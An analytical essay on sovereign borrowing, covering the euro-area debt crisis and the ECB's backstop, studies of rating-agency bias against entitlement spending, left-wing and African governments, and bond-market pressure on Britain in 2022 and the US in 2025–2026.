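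By the summer of 2012 investors were selling Spanish and Italian bonds heavily. On 26 July Draghi, the ECB's president, said that the bank would do "whatever it takes", within its mandate, to preserve the euro. On 6 September the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set out the terms of a backstop (OMT), a promise to buy a government's bonds if markets panicked. The ECB would concentrate on bonds with one to three years left to run and set no limit on the amount in advance. However, the government would first have to agree a programme with the euro area's rescue fund, and the ECB would stop buying if the government broke the terms. Spreads fell across the euro area although the ECB had spent nothing under OMT, as the economist Orkun Saka wrote on VoxEU.

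### Did spreads determine how much governments cut?

The economists Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji argue that high bond spreads pushed governments into austerity. In a VoxEU column, they plotted each country's average spread in 2011 against the size of the austerity measures it introduced that year. A straight line explained 97% of the variation in austerity between countries. Greece had the highest spread and introduced measures equal to more than 10% of GDP per head, while Germany, whose spread is zero by definition, introduced none.

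De Grauwe and Ji then used the ECB's promise to test what had driven spreads. If high spreads reflected weak public finances, they should have fallen only where those finances improved. But between mid-2012 and early 2013, debt rose as a share of GDP in every country they compared, and spreads fell anyway. The size of the rise in debt poorly predicted how far spreads fell. The initial spread explained 97% of the variation in the fall, and every country's spread fell by about the same proportion. De Grauwe and Ji conclude that investors' fear pushed spreads too high and influenced policymakers, leading to excessive austerity.

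They also found that the countries with the harshest austerity in 2011 had the deepest recessions over 2011–12 and the largest later increases in their debt ratios. Those ratios rose partly because GDP shrank. A government that owes 120% of GDP will owe 126% if GDP falls by 5%, even if it borrows nothing more. De Grauwe and Ji accept that southern Europe would have needed austerity anyway, but object to its speed and intensity. They also point out that nothing in the bond market pushed Germany to spend more while the south was cutting.

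The two figures of 97% are weaker evidence than they look, because each comes from one observation per country and the euro area had only 17 members at the time. With so few points, one extreme case can matter a lot. Suppose nine out of ten countries show no relationship between spreads and austerity, but the tenth lies ten standard deviations away from the rest on both measures. A straight line will still explain 83% of the variation. Reaching 97% would take an even more extreme case, so Greece alone probably doesn't account for the result. The austerity data are also rough, because they come from a *Financial Times* tally of measures that governments introduced, which may differ from what they carried out.

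A more serious problem is that high spreads and harsh austerity had causes in common. A government with a deficit of 15% of GDP has more to cut than one with a deficit of 3%, and lenders have more reason to worry about it. Greece, Ireland and Portugal were also under rescue programmes for all or part of 2011, so official lenders were setting conditions for their budgets. Official pressure on Greece began even before the loans. In February 2010 the European Commission recommended that Greece bring its deficit below 3% of GDP by 2012, according to European Sources Online. The chart would look much the same if spreads had shut these countries out of the market and official lenders had then decided how much the countries should cut.

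The proportional fall in the second result is just as consistent with a guarantee from the ECB as with the end of a panic. Suppose that spreads in mid-2012 reflected only each government's true chance of default, and that the ECB's promise then led lenders to expect the ECB to cover half of any loss. Every spread would halve, and the initial spread would explain 100% of the fall. In either case, the ECB's decision lowered governments' borrowing costs while their debts were still growing, a change that governments could not have brought about by cutting their budgets.

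### Countries with their own currency

*Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone* (De Grauwe and Ji, 2013) provides better evidence because it compares euro members with countries outside the euro. It starts from the theory of self-fulfilling default and adds that a government borrowing in its own currency can always get the cash to repay, since its central bank can create it. A euro member cannot give lenders that assurance, so fear of default should cause sudden jumps in euro members' spreads that are unrelated to their finances, and no such jumps in countries outside the euro.

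They tested this with quarterly data from the start of 2000 to the third quarter of 2011 for ten euro members and 14 developed countries with their own currencies, including Britain, Japan and the United States. Their main model for the euro area has this form:

spread = constant + b × debt + c × debt² + other fundamentals + country effect + quarter effect

Debt is measured against either GDP or tax revenue. The other fundamentals are growth, competitiveness and the accumulated balance of trade and income with the rest of the world. The country effect absorbs permanent differences between countries. The quarter effect, which is not one of the fundamentals, captures whatever moved the whole group's spreads in a given quarter.

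Before the financial crisis, lenders paid hardly any attention to government debt in either group of countries. Afterwards, extra debt equal to 10% of GDP was associated with a spread about 116 basis points higher in the euro area and about 25 basis points higher elsewhere, in a simpler version of the model without the squared term. The quarter effects differed even more. They had reached 5.1 percentage points for Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain by the third quarter of 2011, while they stayed close to zero for the countries with their own currencies. De Grauwe and Ji attribute these quarter effects to market sentiment.

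The quarter effect measures whatever the model leaves out, and sentiment is only one possible explanation. Lenders in 2011 were also thinking about future bank rescues, recessions and the chance that a country would leave the euro, none of which appears in past debt ratios. The estimates are also imprecise because the most affected group has only four countries. The comparison with countries that have their own currencies is stronger evidence, because some of them had debts as large and growing as fast. But lenders to those countries face a different risk, because a government that can create money may repay them in a currency that has lost value. De Grauwe and Ji accept that exchange rates probably influence spreads between such countries more than default risk does.

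### The case that lenders were right to worry

On the fundamentals view, spreads rose because lenders finally noticed weaknesses they should have charged for years earlier. Tichy's figures give it a good deal of support, and they can be set beside the share of the rise in spreads between early 2008 and late 2011 that the fundamentals in De Grauwe and Ji's model explain:

| | Government debt, 2008 (% of GDP) | Government debt, 2010 (% of GDP) | Current account deficit, 2008 (% of GDP) | Rise in spread explained by fundamentals |
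|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 99 | 144 | 14.6 | about 60% |
| Ireland | 44 | 94 | 5.2 | about half |
| Portugal | 66 | 94 | 11.6 | about half |
| Spain | 40 | 63 | 9.7 | little |

Greece, Portugal and Spain were running current account deficits of between a tenth and a seventh of their annual output, meaning that each country as a whole spent more than it earned and borrowed the difference from abroad. None of them could devalue its currency to make its exports cheaper. Ireland's government debt more than doubled in two years. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had been warning about Greece since 2005, yet until 2007 the Greek government paid an interest rate only about 0.2 percentage points above the euro-area average.

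If those low spreads were the mistake, the quarter effects of 2010 and 2011 partly measure a correction. *ECB Policy and Eurozone Fragility* (Saka, Fuertes and Kalotychou, 2015) cites several studies that describe the Greek revelations as a "wake-up call" that made investors examine other countries more closely. It also cites work by Aizenman and colleagues that raises another possibility, that lenders were pricing the finances they expected in later years. Greece's deficit does look worse in hindsight than it did to lenders in 2009. Spain fits this view less well, because even after the increase its debt was 63% of GDP, far below Italy's.

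To separate the two explanations, Saka and colleagues compared the year before Draghi's speech of 26 July 2012 with the year after it. Euro members had similar debts in both years and could not devalue in either, but they had the ECB's promise only in the second. If spreads had followed fundamentals alone, the promise should have changed little. The researchers used the daily prices of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, for ten euro members and four other European countries, leaving out Greece for lack of data.

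Saka and colleagues identified the ten days in each year when the price of insuring Spanish debt moved most unexpectedly, and matched them to news reports. Before the speech, bad news about Spain also raised the price of insuring Italian, Belgian, French and Austrian debt. Afterwards it had no such effect on any other euro member. British and Danish prices did not respond significantly in either year. Saka and colleagues then counted the days on which more than 80% of a group of countries had unusually large price rises that general European risk could not explain. The group of Austria, Belgium, France, Italy and Spain had many such days before the speech but, under the looser of two definitions, only three afterwards, two of them just before the ECB published the terms of OMT.

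These five countries formed a group because earlier tests on the same data had linked them, so the count is not fully independent evidence. Also, a Spanish default would have damaged Italy's economy, so by making that default less likely, the ECB would have weakened the link between the two countries even if lenders had been perfectly rational.

Saka and colleagues offer evidence against the suggestion that the ECB simply gave everyone a guarantee. A guarantee should have made lenders care less about each government's finances, but debt, deficits and similar measures explained default insurance prices better after the speech than before. The prices furthest out of line with fundamentals all came from the year before the speech and, excluding Ireland and Portugal, were those of Spain and Italy. This favours the view that weak finances made these countries vulnerable and fear then added to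 what they paid. Weak finances probably mattered more than fear for Greece, and fear probably mattered more for Spain.

### What did the ratings add?

De Grauwe and Ji left ratings out of their model, reasoning that agencies react to spreads. Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011), in *PIGS or Lambs?*, tried to measure how ratings affect spreads. Like Afonso and colleagues, they split each rating into a part that economic measures predict and a remainder, using Fitch's ratings of 26 developed countries from 1999 to 2010. In 2009 and 2010, Fitch rated Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain about 2.3 notches lower than it would have rated other countries with the same fundamentals. Allowing for permanent differences between countries reduced the gap to 1.3 notches.

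They next estimated that each notch of this unexplained markdown raised spreads by 1.35 percentage points. At 2.3 notches, the agencies' harshness would have raised these governments' spreads by about 3.1 percentage points.

The estimate does not support that interpretation. In this step the markdown is the same 2.3 notches for all four countries in both years, and zero for everyone else, so the calculation can show only that spreads in those eight cases were about 3.1 points higher than the other variables predict. Panic, bank losses or fear of a break-up of the euro would have produced the same number. Gärtner and colleagues also looked at the remaining differences between actual and predicted ratings, which vary by country and year. In that comparison, a one-notch difference was associated with a difference of only 23 basis points in spreads. They say readers should take their result "with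 a pinch of salt" because it depends on their model of how Fitch decides.

The timing suggests that the agencies mostly followed the bond markets. Tichy found that spreads had already risen considerably before the big Greek downgrades of April 2010 and the Irish ones that summer and autumn. He thinks the agencies were too lenient for too long. They had kept Greece in the A range through most of 2009 despite riots, a loss of competitiveness and a current account deficit of over 14% of GDP. Moody's also rejected the charge that downgrades were self-fulfilling. "Sovereign ratings have not contributed to the crisis," it said in a statement quoted in TagesWoche's *Integrity of ratings agencies questioned*.

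Studies with finer data suggest that rating agencies both followed the market and pushed it further. *Sovereign credit ratings and financial markets linkages* used daily data for EU countries and found that spreads responded significantly to rating announcements, especially negative ones. Within one to two weeks, ratings and spreads influenced each other, and bad news about lower-rated countries spread to higher-rated ones. *Credit Rating Agency Announcements and the Eurozone Sovereign Debt Crises* found that downgrades in 2011 and 2012 raised French, Italian and Spanish yields and lowered German ones, with no sign that yields predicted the announcements. That is hard to reconcile with Tichy's chronology, though the two cover different countries and mostly different periods. Downgrades probably made a bad situation worse, but nobody has measured well by how much.

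### Who narrowed the choices?

Bondholders would not lend to Greece at a rate it could afford, so it could no longer rely on private money while it closed its deficit slowly. Without the rescue loans it would have had to close the gap almost at once or stop paying its debts. The official lenders therefore gave Greece more time than the market would have, but they also decided what it had to do in return. At Cannes, Merkel and Sarkozy told Papandreou what his referendum would mean and when Greece would receive its loans. Bond prices had made him dependent on those lenders, but the terms were a political decision by governments that answered to their own voters.

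The bond market's role was more direct in Italy. Each rise in the yield made delay more expensive, and the government had no rescue programme, so it still depended on investors to lend to it. Even there, other people had choices. Deputies could have kept Berlusconi in office, and the ECB, which was already buying some government bonds, could have promised ten months sooner to buy them without limit. De Grauwe and Ji argue that earlier action by the ECB might have avoided much of the panic and the excessive austerity.

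Rating agencies appear to have been the weakest of these influences, except where official rules gave their opinions force. In 2011 they warned that they would treat it as a default even if creditors voluntarily gave Greece longer to repay. Tichy notes that this warning mattered only because of the ECB's rules on which bonds banks could use as collateral. The agencies also judged the rescuers, and nine of the 29 reasons Tichy counted for downgrading Greece concerned the slow and quarrelsome rescue negotiations or the inadequacy of the rescue.

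The euro's design made investors' fears dangerous for member governments, because until 2012 no one had promised to lend to those governments without limit in a panic. The ECB's promise that year did not fully restore their discretion, because a government that used the backstop to escape pressure from investors would have had to accept conditions set by officials.

Italy never had to use it, but the political effect was still large. In December 2012 Monti announced his resignation and Berlusconi prepared to run again. The ten-year yield rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, according to DW's *Markets slip as Monti resigns* (2012). If Italy owed 118% of GDP and refinanced an eighth of it each year, this rise would cost about 0.06% of GDP in the first year. Borrowing at the November 2011 yield of 7.25% instead of 4.8% would have cost a further 0.36% of GDP.

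## Which policies do credit ratings penalise, and why?

Rating agencies judge governments even when markets are calm, and the way an agency builds its score can make some policies more expensive than others. Moody's has denied having such preferences, calling itself "agnostic" about whether a government balances its budget by raising taxes or cutting spending, in a statement that Barta and Makszin quote in their summary for Cambridge University Press.

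If that is right, two governments with the same deficit, growth and inflation should get the same rating however they spend their money. Barta and Johnston (2019), in *Entitlements in the crosshairs*, tested this on the ratings of 23 rich countries from 1995 to 2014 and found that S&P, Moody's and Fitch all gave lower ratings to countries that spent more on entitlements, the benefits a government must by law pay to everyone who qualifies, such as pensions, unemployment benefit and sick pay.

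### How large is the penalty?

For each kind of spending, Barta and Johnston tested whether a country's rating was lower in years when it spent more. They controlled for the budget balance, unemployment, inflation, growth, trade, the party in power and permanent differences between countries. The table shows the change in rating, in notches, associated with a one standard deviation increase in spending. Standard deviation measures how widely spending varies in the sample. For entitlement spending, one standard deviation is about 3.6% of GDP, judging by their coefficients.

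| Increase of one standard deviation in | S&P | Moody's | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlement spending | −1.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Generosity of social insurance | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Public employees' pay | higher rating | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Services such as health care and education | no clear effect | higher rating | lower rating |

The generosity index covers what share of lost income the insurance replaces, for how long, and how easily people qualify. Entitlement spending rises automatically in a recession, but the rules usually stay the same, so the index is a useful check. The agencies mainly penalised generous unemployment and sickness insurance. Only Fitch gave significantly lower ratings to countries with more generous pensions.

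The results on entitlement spending for S&P and Moody's depend heavily on the years of the European debt crisis. When Barta and Johnston left out 2009 to 2014, the estimated penalties at these two agencies shrank to about a quarter of their size and could have arisen by chance. In those years recessions were pushing up benefit spending as a share of GDP just as the agencies were downgrading governments for many other reasons. Fitch's penalty on entitlement spending remained without those years, as did S&P's penalty on generous unemployment insurance.

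### Do investors share the agencies' view?

In a second test, Barta and Johnston checked whether the agencies were simply repeating what investors already think by adding spreads over US government bonds to the same model. Among cases with the same spread, ratings were still lower where entitlements were higher. When they modelled spreads instead, neither entitlement spending nor the generosity of social insurance made a significant difference among cases with the same average rating.

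They conclude that the penalty comes from the agencies and reaches governments through their ratings. By this route, they calculate, one standard deviation more entitlement spending adds 80 to 188 basis points to a country's spread. (That assumes a higher price per notch than the 50 or so basis points in the estimates by Afonso and colleagues.)

If this is right, a private firm's scoring method has raised borrowing costs for countries with high spending on pensions and unemployment benefit, which investors would not have done by themselves. But the same result could appear if investors disliked entitlements all along. Suppose investors and agencies agree that entitlements are risky, and ratings summarise that shared opinion well. A country with high entitlements can then have the same rating as a country with low entitlements only if it is stronger in some other way, and investors will charge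 both the same. Entitlements will seem not to affect spreads once ratings are held fixed. Holding spreads fixed does not solve this either, because spreads also move with panics, exchange rates and news, so they are a noisy measure of investors' views on welfare spending.

The findings on public pay are better evidence that agencies and investors judge policies differently. Higher pay for public employees was associated with significantly higher spreads, but no agency gave lower ratings to governments that paid more, and S&P gave them higher ones.

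### Why an agency would mark down spending that is hard to cut

Barta and Johnston begin their explanation with the rules that tie investors to ratings. Investors want ratings that seldom move because every change costs them money when it obliges a fund to sell bonds or a bank to hold more capital. Moody's acknowledged in 2006 that investors want stability as well as accuracy because "rating changes have real consequences". An agency that revised its ratings with every new set of figures would lose users, and a rating that few investors use is worth little to the borrowers who pay for it.

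Agencies hold ratings steady through minor news. A rating can then fall far behind events, forcing the agency to cut it by several notches at once. Investors lose money on such a cut, known as a rating failure, and the agency loses credibility. The agency can protect itself by giving a lower rating from the start to any country whose finances would deteriorate sharply in a recession.

Suppose two countries both merit AA on what is known today. In a severe recession, the first could trim its spending and would merit AA-, while the second could not and would merit BBB+. An agency that never wants to cut a rating by more than two notches at once can leave the first country at AA. It has to rate the second no higher than A, three notches below what it merits now. This lower rating raises the second country's borrowing costs every year, whether or not the recession comes.

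Entitlements are the obvious candidates for a ratings penalty because ministers cannot cut them without new legislation, large numbers of voters depend on them, and more people claim them when the economy shrinks. A government can restrain spending on health care or housing more quietly, by lengthening waiting lists or letting quality slip. S&P's criteria from 2010 are also consistent with this explanation. Under them, analysts consider how a borrower's credit would hold up under moderate stress, such as the American recession of 1982, even though S&P does not necessarily expect such stress.

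The agencies' preference comes from their need for stable ratings, which regulation partly creates, and not necessarily from any dislike of the welfare state. Barta and Johnston object that public rules therefore help to penalise the choices of elected governments, although no legislature decided that pensions should cost more to finance than schools.

Their third test was whether the penalty arrives slowly, as it should if it is a form of long-term insurance. A lasting rise in entitlement spending of about 2.4% of GDP was eventually associated with a rating one notch lower at S&P. The figure was 2.2% at Moody's and 1.6% at Fitch. An immediate one-notch drop would have required a rise of nearly 10% of GDP at Moody's and over 15% at Fitch, and S&P showed no significant immediate reaction. This fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it over other explanations. Last year's rating alone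 explains 89% to 95% of the variation in this year's, so almost anything that affects ratings will have most of its effect later.

Some of the results fit less well with the idea that agencies penalise spending that is hard to cut. S&P's methodology lists public wages, pensions and health care as spending to examine when judging how easily a government could make cuts, and Barta and Johnston expected a penalty on public pay. They suggest that S&P's ratings were higher instead because of Scandinavia, where public employment is high and governments are clean and efficient. But their model controls for permanent differences between countries, so a long-standing Scandinavian reputation can't be the reason. The weak result for pensions is also hard to explain this way, since few benefits are harder to cut. Unemployment insurance, the benefit whose cost rises most directly when people lose their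 jobs, drew a more consistent penalty. The agencies may worry more about how far spending jumps in a recession than about how hard it is to reduce.

### Left-wing governments

Ratings also vary with who governs. In most of Barta and Johnston's models, social democratic governments had lower ratings than conservative or liberal ones, by less than a notch. The gap was larger for Christian democratic governments and exceeded a notch in some models. Christian democrats are to the right of social democrats, but their governments had the most generous social insurance in the sample. Rating agencies therefore seem more wary of entitlements than hostile to the left in general.

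In *Arbiters or Meddlers?*, Johnston and Barta (2017) looked for the same preference in S&P's reports. They combined more than 600 reports on European countries from 1999 to 2012 with economic data and the manifestos of the governing parties. S&P rated left-wing governments lower than their fiscal and economic figures implied. When the left was in power, S&P was also more likely to criticise day-to-day politics and to question the government's promises and forecasts. Decisions to maintain the size of the state or its welfare commitments also counted against a country.

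*The politics of creditworthiness* (Barta and Makszin, 2020), a study of S&P's reports, found that the agency examined policy, including welfare reform and privatisation, about equally closely in every group of countries. Before the financial crisis, S&P wrote less about politics in rich countries and in those about to join the European Union, but afterwards it wrote about politics everywhere. Barta and Makszin think agencies look harder at politics when they are less certain about a country.

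Kapstein, Rexer and colleagues (2024), in *Penalties and Premiums in Sovereign Credit Ratings*, found no support in data on 95 countries for the penalty on left-wing governments that Barta and Johnston reported in 2018. Both results can be true, because Barta and Johnston compare a rich country under one government with the same country under another, while Kapstein and colleagues mostly compare different countries, at every level of development. The comparison within one country is more relevant to a party deciding what to promise voters.

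Any penalty on left-wing governments might accurately reflect their risk of default. *Sovereign Spreads and the Political Leaning of Nations* sets out a model in which voters reward governments for public spending, and reward the left slightly more than the right. In that model, a country that elects the left more often is more likely to default and pays more to borrow, even though lenders have no prejudice. Governments may also change their policies before a penalty appears in their borrowing costs. According to The Loop, a political science blog, left-wing governments with high debts impose more austerity than right-wing ones to borrow at similar rates.

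### Favoured countries and partisan analysts

Kapstein and colleagues were mainly interested in geography. They used machine learning to select the economic and political facts that best predicted ratings from 2002 to 2019. These included income per head, debt, the quality of regulation and past defaults. The model explained about 90% of the variation in the ratings of countries not used to train it. They then tested whether belonging to some group still made a difference to a country's rating.

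Members of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, had ratings 1.2 notches higher than the model implied. The premium was 1.1 notches for EU members and 0.6 for OECD members. Southeast Asian countries had ratings 1.2 notches lower than implied. Kapstein and colleagues estimate that these deviations widen the gap in borrowing costs between the G7 and Southeast Asia by about 63 basis points. They also found that African countries had ratings 0.9 notches higher than the model implied, although African governments say their ratings are too low.

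Some of these premiums may be justified. Kapstein and colleagues accept that analysts could reasonably expect other members or the ECB to help an EU country in trouble, as happened after 2010. The method can also miss bias because its model is trained on the ratings. If agencies mark every country down too far for some policy, the model reproduces the penalty and the method detects no bias. An AI-derived score trained on past ratings could inherit the penalty in the same way.

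To test whether the ratings were wrong, and not merely uneven, they compared the returns on two bond portfolios. One held bonds that their own model would have rated investment grade, and the other held bonds that the agencies did rate investment grade. The first earned 14 basis points a year more, and the variance of its returns was 2% lower. This is only weak evidence of mispricing, because governments rarely default and a risky portfolio can look safe for 17 years by luck.

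Ratings also vary with the politics of the individual analyst. Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2018), in *Partisan Professionals*, matched 557 American analysts at the three agencies to voter records and compared Democrats and Republicans who were rating the same company in the same quarter. Each quarter, analysts whose party did not hold the presidency moved ratings down by 0.013 notches more than their colleagues did. Over a four-year term, this adds up to 0.21 notches, or about one extra one-notch downgrade for every five companies, and adds 5.9 basis points to bond yields. The gap was wider among analysts who voted more often and vanished for companies that depend little on the state of the economy, which suggests that the analysts disagreed about where the economy was heading.

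The study covered ratings of companies, not governments. The effect also reverses with each change of president, so much of it may cancel out over time, whereas a preference shared by all three agencies does not cancel out in this way.

### The African complaint

African governments have made the most organised case against the agencies. In *Africa Sovereign Credit Rating Review*, written for bodies of the African Union and the United Nations, Nkhalamba, Mutize and colleagues (2026) complain that ratings lag behind reform, that companies and banks can rarely get a better rating than their government, and that agencies treat a shift to domestic borrowing as a sign of distress. The journalist Nghiinomenwa-vali Hangala reports another complaint, that the agencies refuse to base analysts in African countries.

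Some of the review's examples are weak. It criticises Moody's for leaving South Africa at Ba2 after S&P raised the country's rating in late 2025. The review lists the new S&P rating as BB+, but allAfrica's *Growth Drives African Sovereign Ratings to Highest Level Since 2020* gives it as BB, which is equivalent to Ba2. If BB is correct, S&P had only raised its rating to Moody's level. The review also faults the agencies for downgrading Senegal despite strong demand for its bonds on the regional market, but it reports that the downgrades followed audits that uncovered a large amount of undisclosed debt.

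Fitch cut its rating of Afreximbank, a development bank backed by African governments, to BBB- in June 2025 because it estimated that 7.1% of the bank's loans were non-performing. The bank's own figure was 2.44%. Nearly the whole difference comes from loans to the governments of Ghana, South Sudan and Zambia, which Fitch's definition of non-performing included and the bank's did not. Agencies in Japan and China looked at the same loans and kept the bank in the A range, partly because they expected governments to repay it ahead of other creditors.

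The agencies reply that their ratings follow economic conditions. S&P attributes its seven African upgrades in 2025 mainly to better growth prospects and reform, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Africa Credit Rating Trends 2025 In Review*. The North Africa Post reported that upgrades outnumbered downgrades again in the first half of 2026. These upgrades show that agencies respond to good news, but they do not show whether the ratings were fair to begin with. Fitch defends the use of committee judgement by saying that "no quantitative model can fully capture all relevant influences on sovereign creditworthiness".

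### Bias or sound judgement?

Fitch has a point, and it applies to entitlements as well. Lenders need to know what a government could repay in a bad year, which determined the cost of borrowing in the earlier refinancing example. Benefits that grow in a recession and that parliament will not cut reduce that amount. Barta and Johnston describe the agencies' concern with such swings as partly "extraneous to creditworthiness", which seems too strong. That description fits only the part of the markdown that exceeds the real risk and serves to spare the agency an embarrassing downgrade. Nobody has measured how large that part is. Barta (2024) argues in *Rating Politics* that penalties on social spending could even be self-defeating, because they may damage growth and stability and so weaken a country's ability to repay.

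In *Sovereign Credit Ratings in Developing Countries*, a review for the French development agency, Loussouarn and Vasse (2025) count a rating's departure from the figures as bias only if it is subjective, systematic and wrong. Showing that a rating was wrong requires comparing it with what happened later. For example, if countries with generous entitlements default less often than other countries with the same rating, the agencies have been too harsh on them.

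Loussouarn and Vasse made this comparison between regions and found only 51 defaults between 1990 and 2023 by governments with a rating from Fitch or S&P. At most rating levels, Latin American countries defaulted more often than the world average, and those in sub-Saharan Africa often defaulted less. Taken at face value, this means agencies overrate Latin America and underrate Africa. Kapstein and colleagues found the opposite, though with less certainty about Latin America. Loussouarn and Vasse warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases. Many African governments also had no rating when they defaulted in the 1990s and 2000s, so the count excludes those defaults.

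There is even less evidence about the welfare state in rich countries, with only three defaults in the whole period. Suppose that 4% of governments with modest entitlements default within five years, but only 2% of equally rated governments with generous ones. A researcher would need about 1,100 separate five-year histories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Barta and Johnston's sample of 23 countries over 20 years provides 92 across both groups.

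Recessions are more common than defaults, so a better test might be whether generous entitlements predicted larger increases in debt in 2009 and 2020 among countries that began with similar finances. Fitch publishes the result of its statistical model and how many notches its committee then raised or lowered it, so researchers could also check whether those adjustments predicted anything.

The stability motive needs a different test. When American regulators certified Dominion's ratings, investors had to start acting on them. If agencies penalise entitlements because investors want stable ratings, Dominion should then have become harsher on countries with generous benefits, whereas certification should have made no difference if the penalty reflects only default risk.

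## How much freedom do governments keep under market pressure?

In 1997 the political scientist Layna Mosley asked professional investors in London and Frankfurt how they judged governments. In rich democracies, they watched inflation, the deficit and a few other overall figures, and paid little attention to how a government raised or spent its money. These investors were less demanding than some scholars had suggested in arguing that financial markets disliked left-wing governments and made it very hard for them to carry out their policies.

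*Room to Move* (Mosley, 2000) called the pressure on these governments "strong but narrowly defined". On this account, lenders charge about the same to a government that taxes 48% of GDP and spends 50% as to one that taxes 33% and spends 35%, because both have a deficit of 2%. If either deficit grows to 8%, lenders will react quickly. A government can therefore have a large welfare state as long as it's willing to tax for it.

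Investors have a practical reason for ignoring the details. Studying the pension rules of 20 countries takes time, and is only worthwhile if the rules affect the chance of getting the money back. In the 1990s investors assumed that rich countries would repay, so they worried mainly about inflation and exchange rates. Poorer countries might default, so investors also looked at what those governments spent money on and who might win the next election. The freedom that Mosley found in rich countries depended on lenders' confidence that they would be repaid, which Greece lost in 2010.

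Mosley (2019) describes the limits of her interviews in *Reflections*. She found interviewees by writing letters and took notes instead of recording, and she would now report who had declined to meet her. Her statistical analysis of interest rates agreed with what the investors told her, though. A bigger problem is that she may have met investors in an unusually relaxed period, since De Grauwe and Ji found that lenders hardly reacted to government debt before the financial crisis.

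Later research suggests that even poorer countries have more freedom than their politicians fear. *The Politics of Government Borrowing*, Kalyanpur's review of the field, describes a study by Mosley and others that compared spreads in the 90 days around elections with spreads in normal periods. The study covered 117 elections in 47 developing countries from 1995 to 2016. Spreads moved unusually in only 27% of all the elections and in 28% of those the left won, though they became more volatile from day to day under new left-wing governments. But spreads may also stay normal because the winner has already promised investors what they want.

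In *Credit Rating Agencies and the IPE* (international political economy), Soudis (2015) makes a similar case about the agencies. Soudis found a clear trend towards deregulation and market reform in most rated countries. But countries with low ratings or frequent downgrades reformed in much the same way as highly rated ones. This held for labour and business regulation, inflation, property rights and the size of the public sector. If downgrades pushed governments into reform, countries with more downgrades should have reformed more.

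This is good evidence against the idea that governments privatise in response to downgrades. It is weaker evidence against influence through fear of a downgrade, because a government that reformed to keep its high rating would look the same in these data as one that no agency had influenced.

### What three downgrades did to the United States

De Grauwe and Ji's argument about the euro implies that a government is safer from panic if it borrows in its own currency and its central bank is willing to create money to buy its bonds. The American downgrades give some idea of how much protection this provides.

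S&P took away the United States' top credit rating on Friday 5 August 2011. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, known as Treasuries, fell from about 2.6% that day to about 2.4% on the Monday, and was below 2% by September. Share prices were dropping, and investors seeking safety bought the bonds that S&P had just downgraded, a reaction that Fortune (2025) calls paradoxical. CME Group's *Explore Topics and Trends impacting today's markets* attributes the market's stability partly to the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency, which led other countries' central banks to keep buying Treasuries.

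Fitch also downgraded US government debt, on 1 August 2023. The ten-year yield was just over 4% and hardly moved the next day, but it reached almost 5% in October. Advisor Perspectives (2025) calls the effect of this downgrade less immediately obvious but "insidious". Fitch's opinion probably explains little of the rise, though, because the Treasury announced larger bond sales that week and investors were coming to expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep interest rates high.

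Moody's was the last of the three main agencies to cut the United States' top rating, on Friday 16 May 2025. It blamed successive presidents and Congress for the growing deficit, according to Bloomberg's *‘Sell America’ Is Back as Moody’s Pushes 30-Year Yield to 5%* (2025). *Bond Market Update* reports that the ten-year yield rose to 4.56% before the American market opened on Monday and ended the day at 4.47%. The thirty-year yield rose to 5.04% and fell back to 4.94%. Axios' *Markets flinch on Moody's news* (2025) noted that most buyers of Treasuries don't rely on the agencies' assessments. Congress was working on large tax cuts at the time and still passed them in July.

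The rules helped, as did the currency. All three agencies stopped at AA+ or its equivalent, and at that level the Basel standards still don't require banks to hold capital against the debt. The downgrades therefore tested what investors thought of a rating, but revealed little about what happens when a rule forces them to sell.

Other governments have tried to get the same protection. According to Kalyanpur, the share of non-OECD government bonds that were in the borrower's own currency rose from 56% in 1990 to 92% in 2010. Lenders know that a government could let inflation erode what it owes on such bonds, so they tend to fall due sooner and pay more interest, as Mosley notes in *The Politics of Sovereign Finance*.

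### Budgets that changed and budgets that did not

Britain has its own currency and central bank, yet in 2022 its government dropped most of a budget within 24 days of announcing it. On 23 September the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts of about £45 billion a year, with no plan to pay for them and no forecast from the official budget watchdog. The yield on thirty-year government bonds rose from under 4% to over 5% within a week. Some of the rise came from forced selling. Many pension funds had invested borrowed money on terms that required them to find cash when bond prices fell, so they sold bonds, and prices fell further. On 28 September the Bank of England promised to buy long-dated bonds until 14 October, and the yield dropped by about a percentage point that day.

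The first reversal had more to do with party politics than with bondholders. On 3 October, while the Bank was still buying bonds, the government dropped its plan to abolish the top rate of income tax after Conservative members of parliament said they wouldn't vote for it. That tax cut was worth only about £2 billion a year. The larger reversals look more like market pressure, because they came as the Bank's support ran out. On 14 October, the last day of purchases, the prime minister, Liz Truss, dismissed Kwarteng and restored a rise in corporation tax worth about £18 billion a year. Three days later the new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled nearly all the remaining tax cuts. Truss resigned on 20 October because her party had stopped supporting her. The rating agencies played little part, and S&P changed only the outlook on its rating, a week after the budget.

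In April 2025 US President Donald Trump also gave way. On 2 April he announced tariffs on imports from most countries, and within a week the ten-year Treasury yield rose from about 4% to 4.5%. On 9 April he suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days and told reporters that he had been watching the bond market, where people were "getting a little queasy". The yield was one reason among several, since share prices had also fallen steeply and business leaders were lobbying him, but he had refused to suspend the tariffs while only share prices were falling.

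The strain in August 2026 was more drawn out and led to a much smaller change. Investors had been reluctant to buy long-term Treasuries since late June, and the thirty-year yield had reached its highest level in about 19 years. On 19 August the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expanded the government's buybacks, in which the Treasury buys old bonds before they fall due and pays for them by selling new debt. The Treasury had published its planned schedule only two weeks earlier (National Mortgage News, *Bessent deploys debt buybacks in sign of concern over yield rise*, 2026). Cox reported that the maximum size of each purchase would rise from $2 billion to at least $4 billion between 9 September and 4 November (*Treasury doubles debt buybacks as Bessent moves to steady bond market*, 2026).

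| | Ten-year yield | Thirty-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August, before the announcement | about 4.71% | about 5.29% |
| 19 August, after it | 4.65% | 5.20% |
| 20 August | 4.70% | 5.24% |
| 21 August | 4.74% | 5.27% |
| 2 October | 5.27% | |

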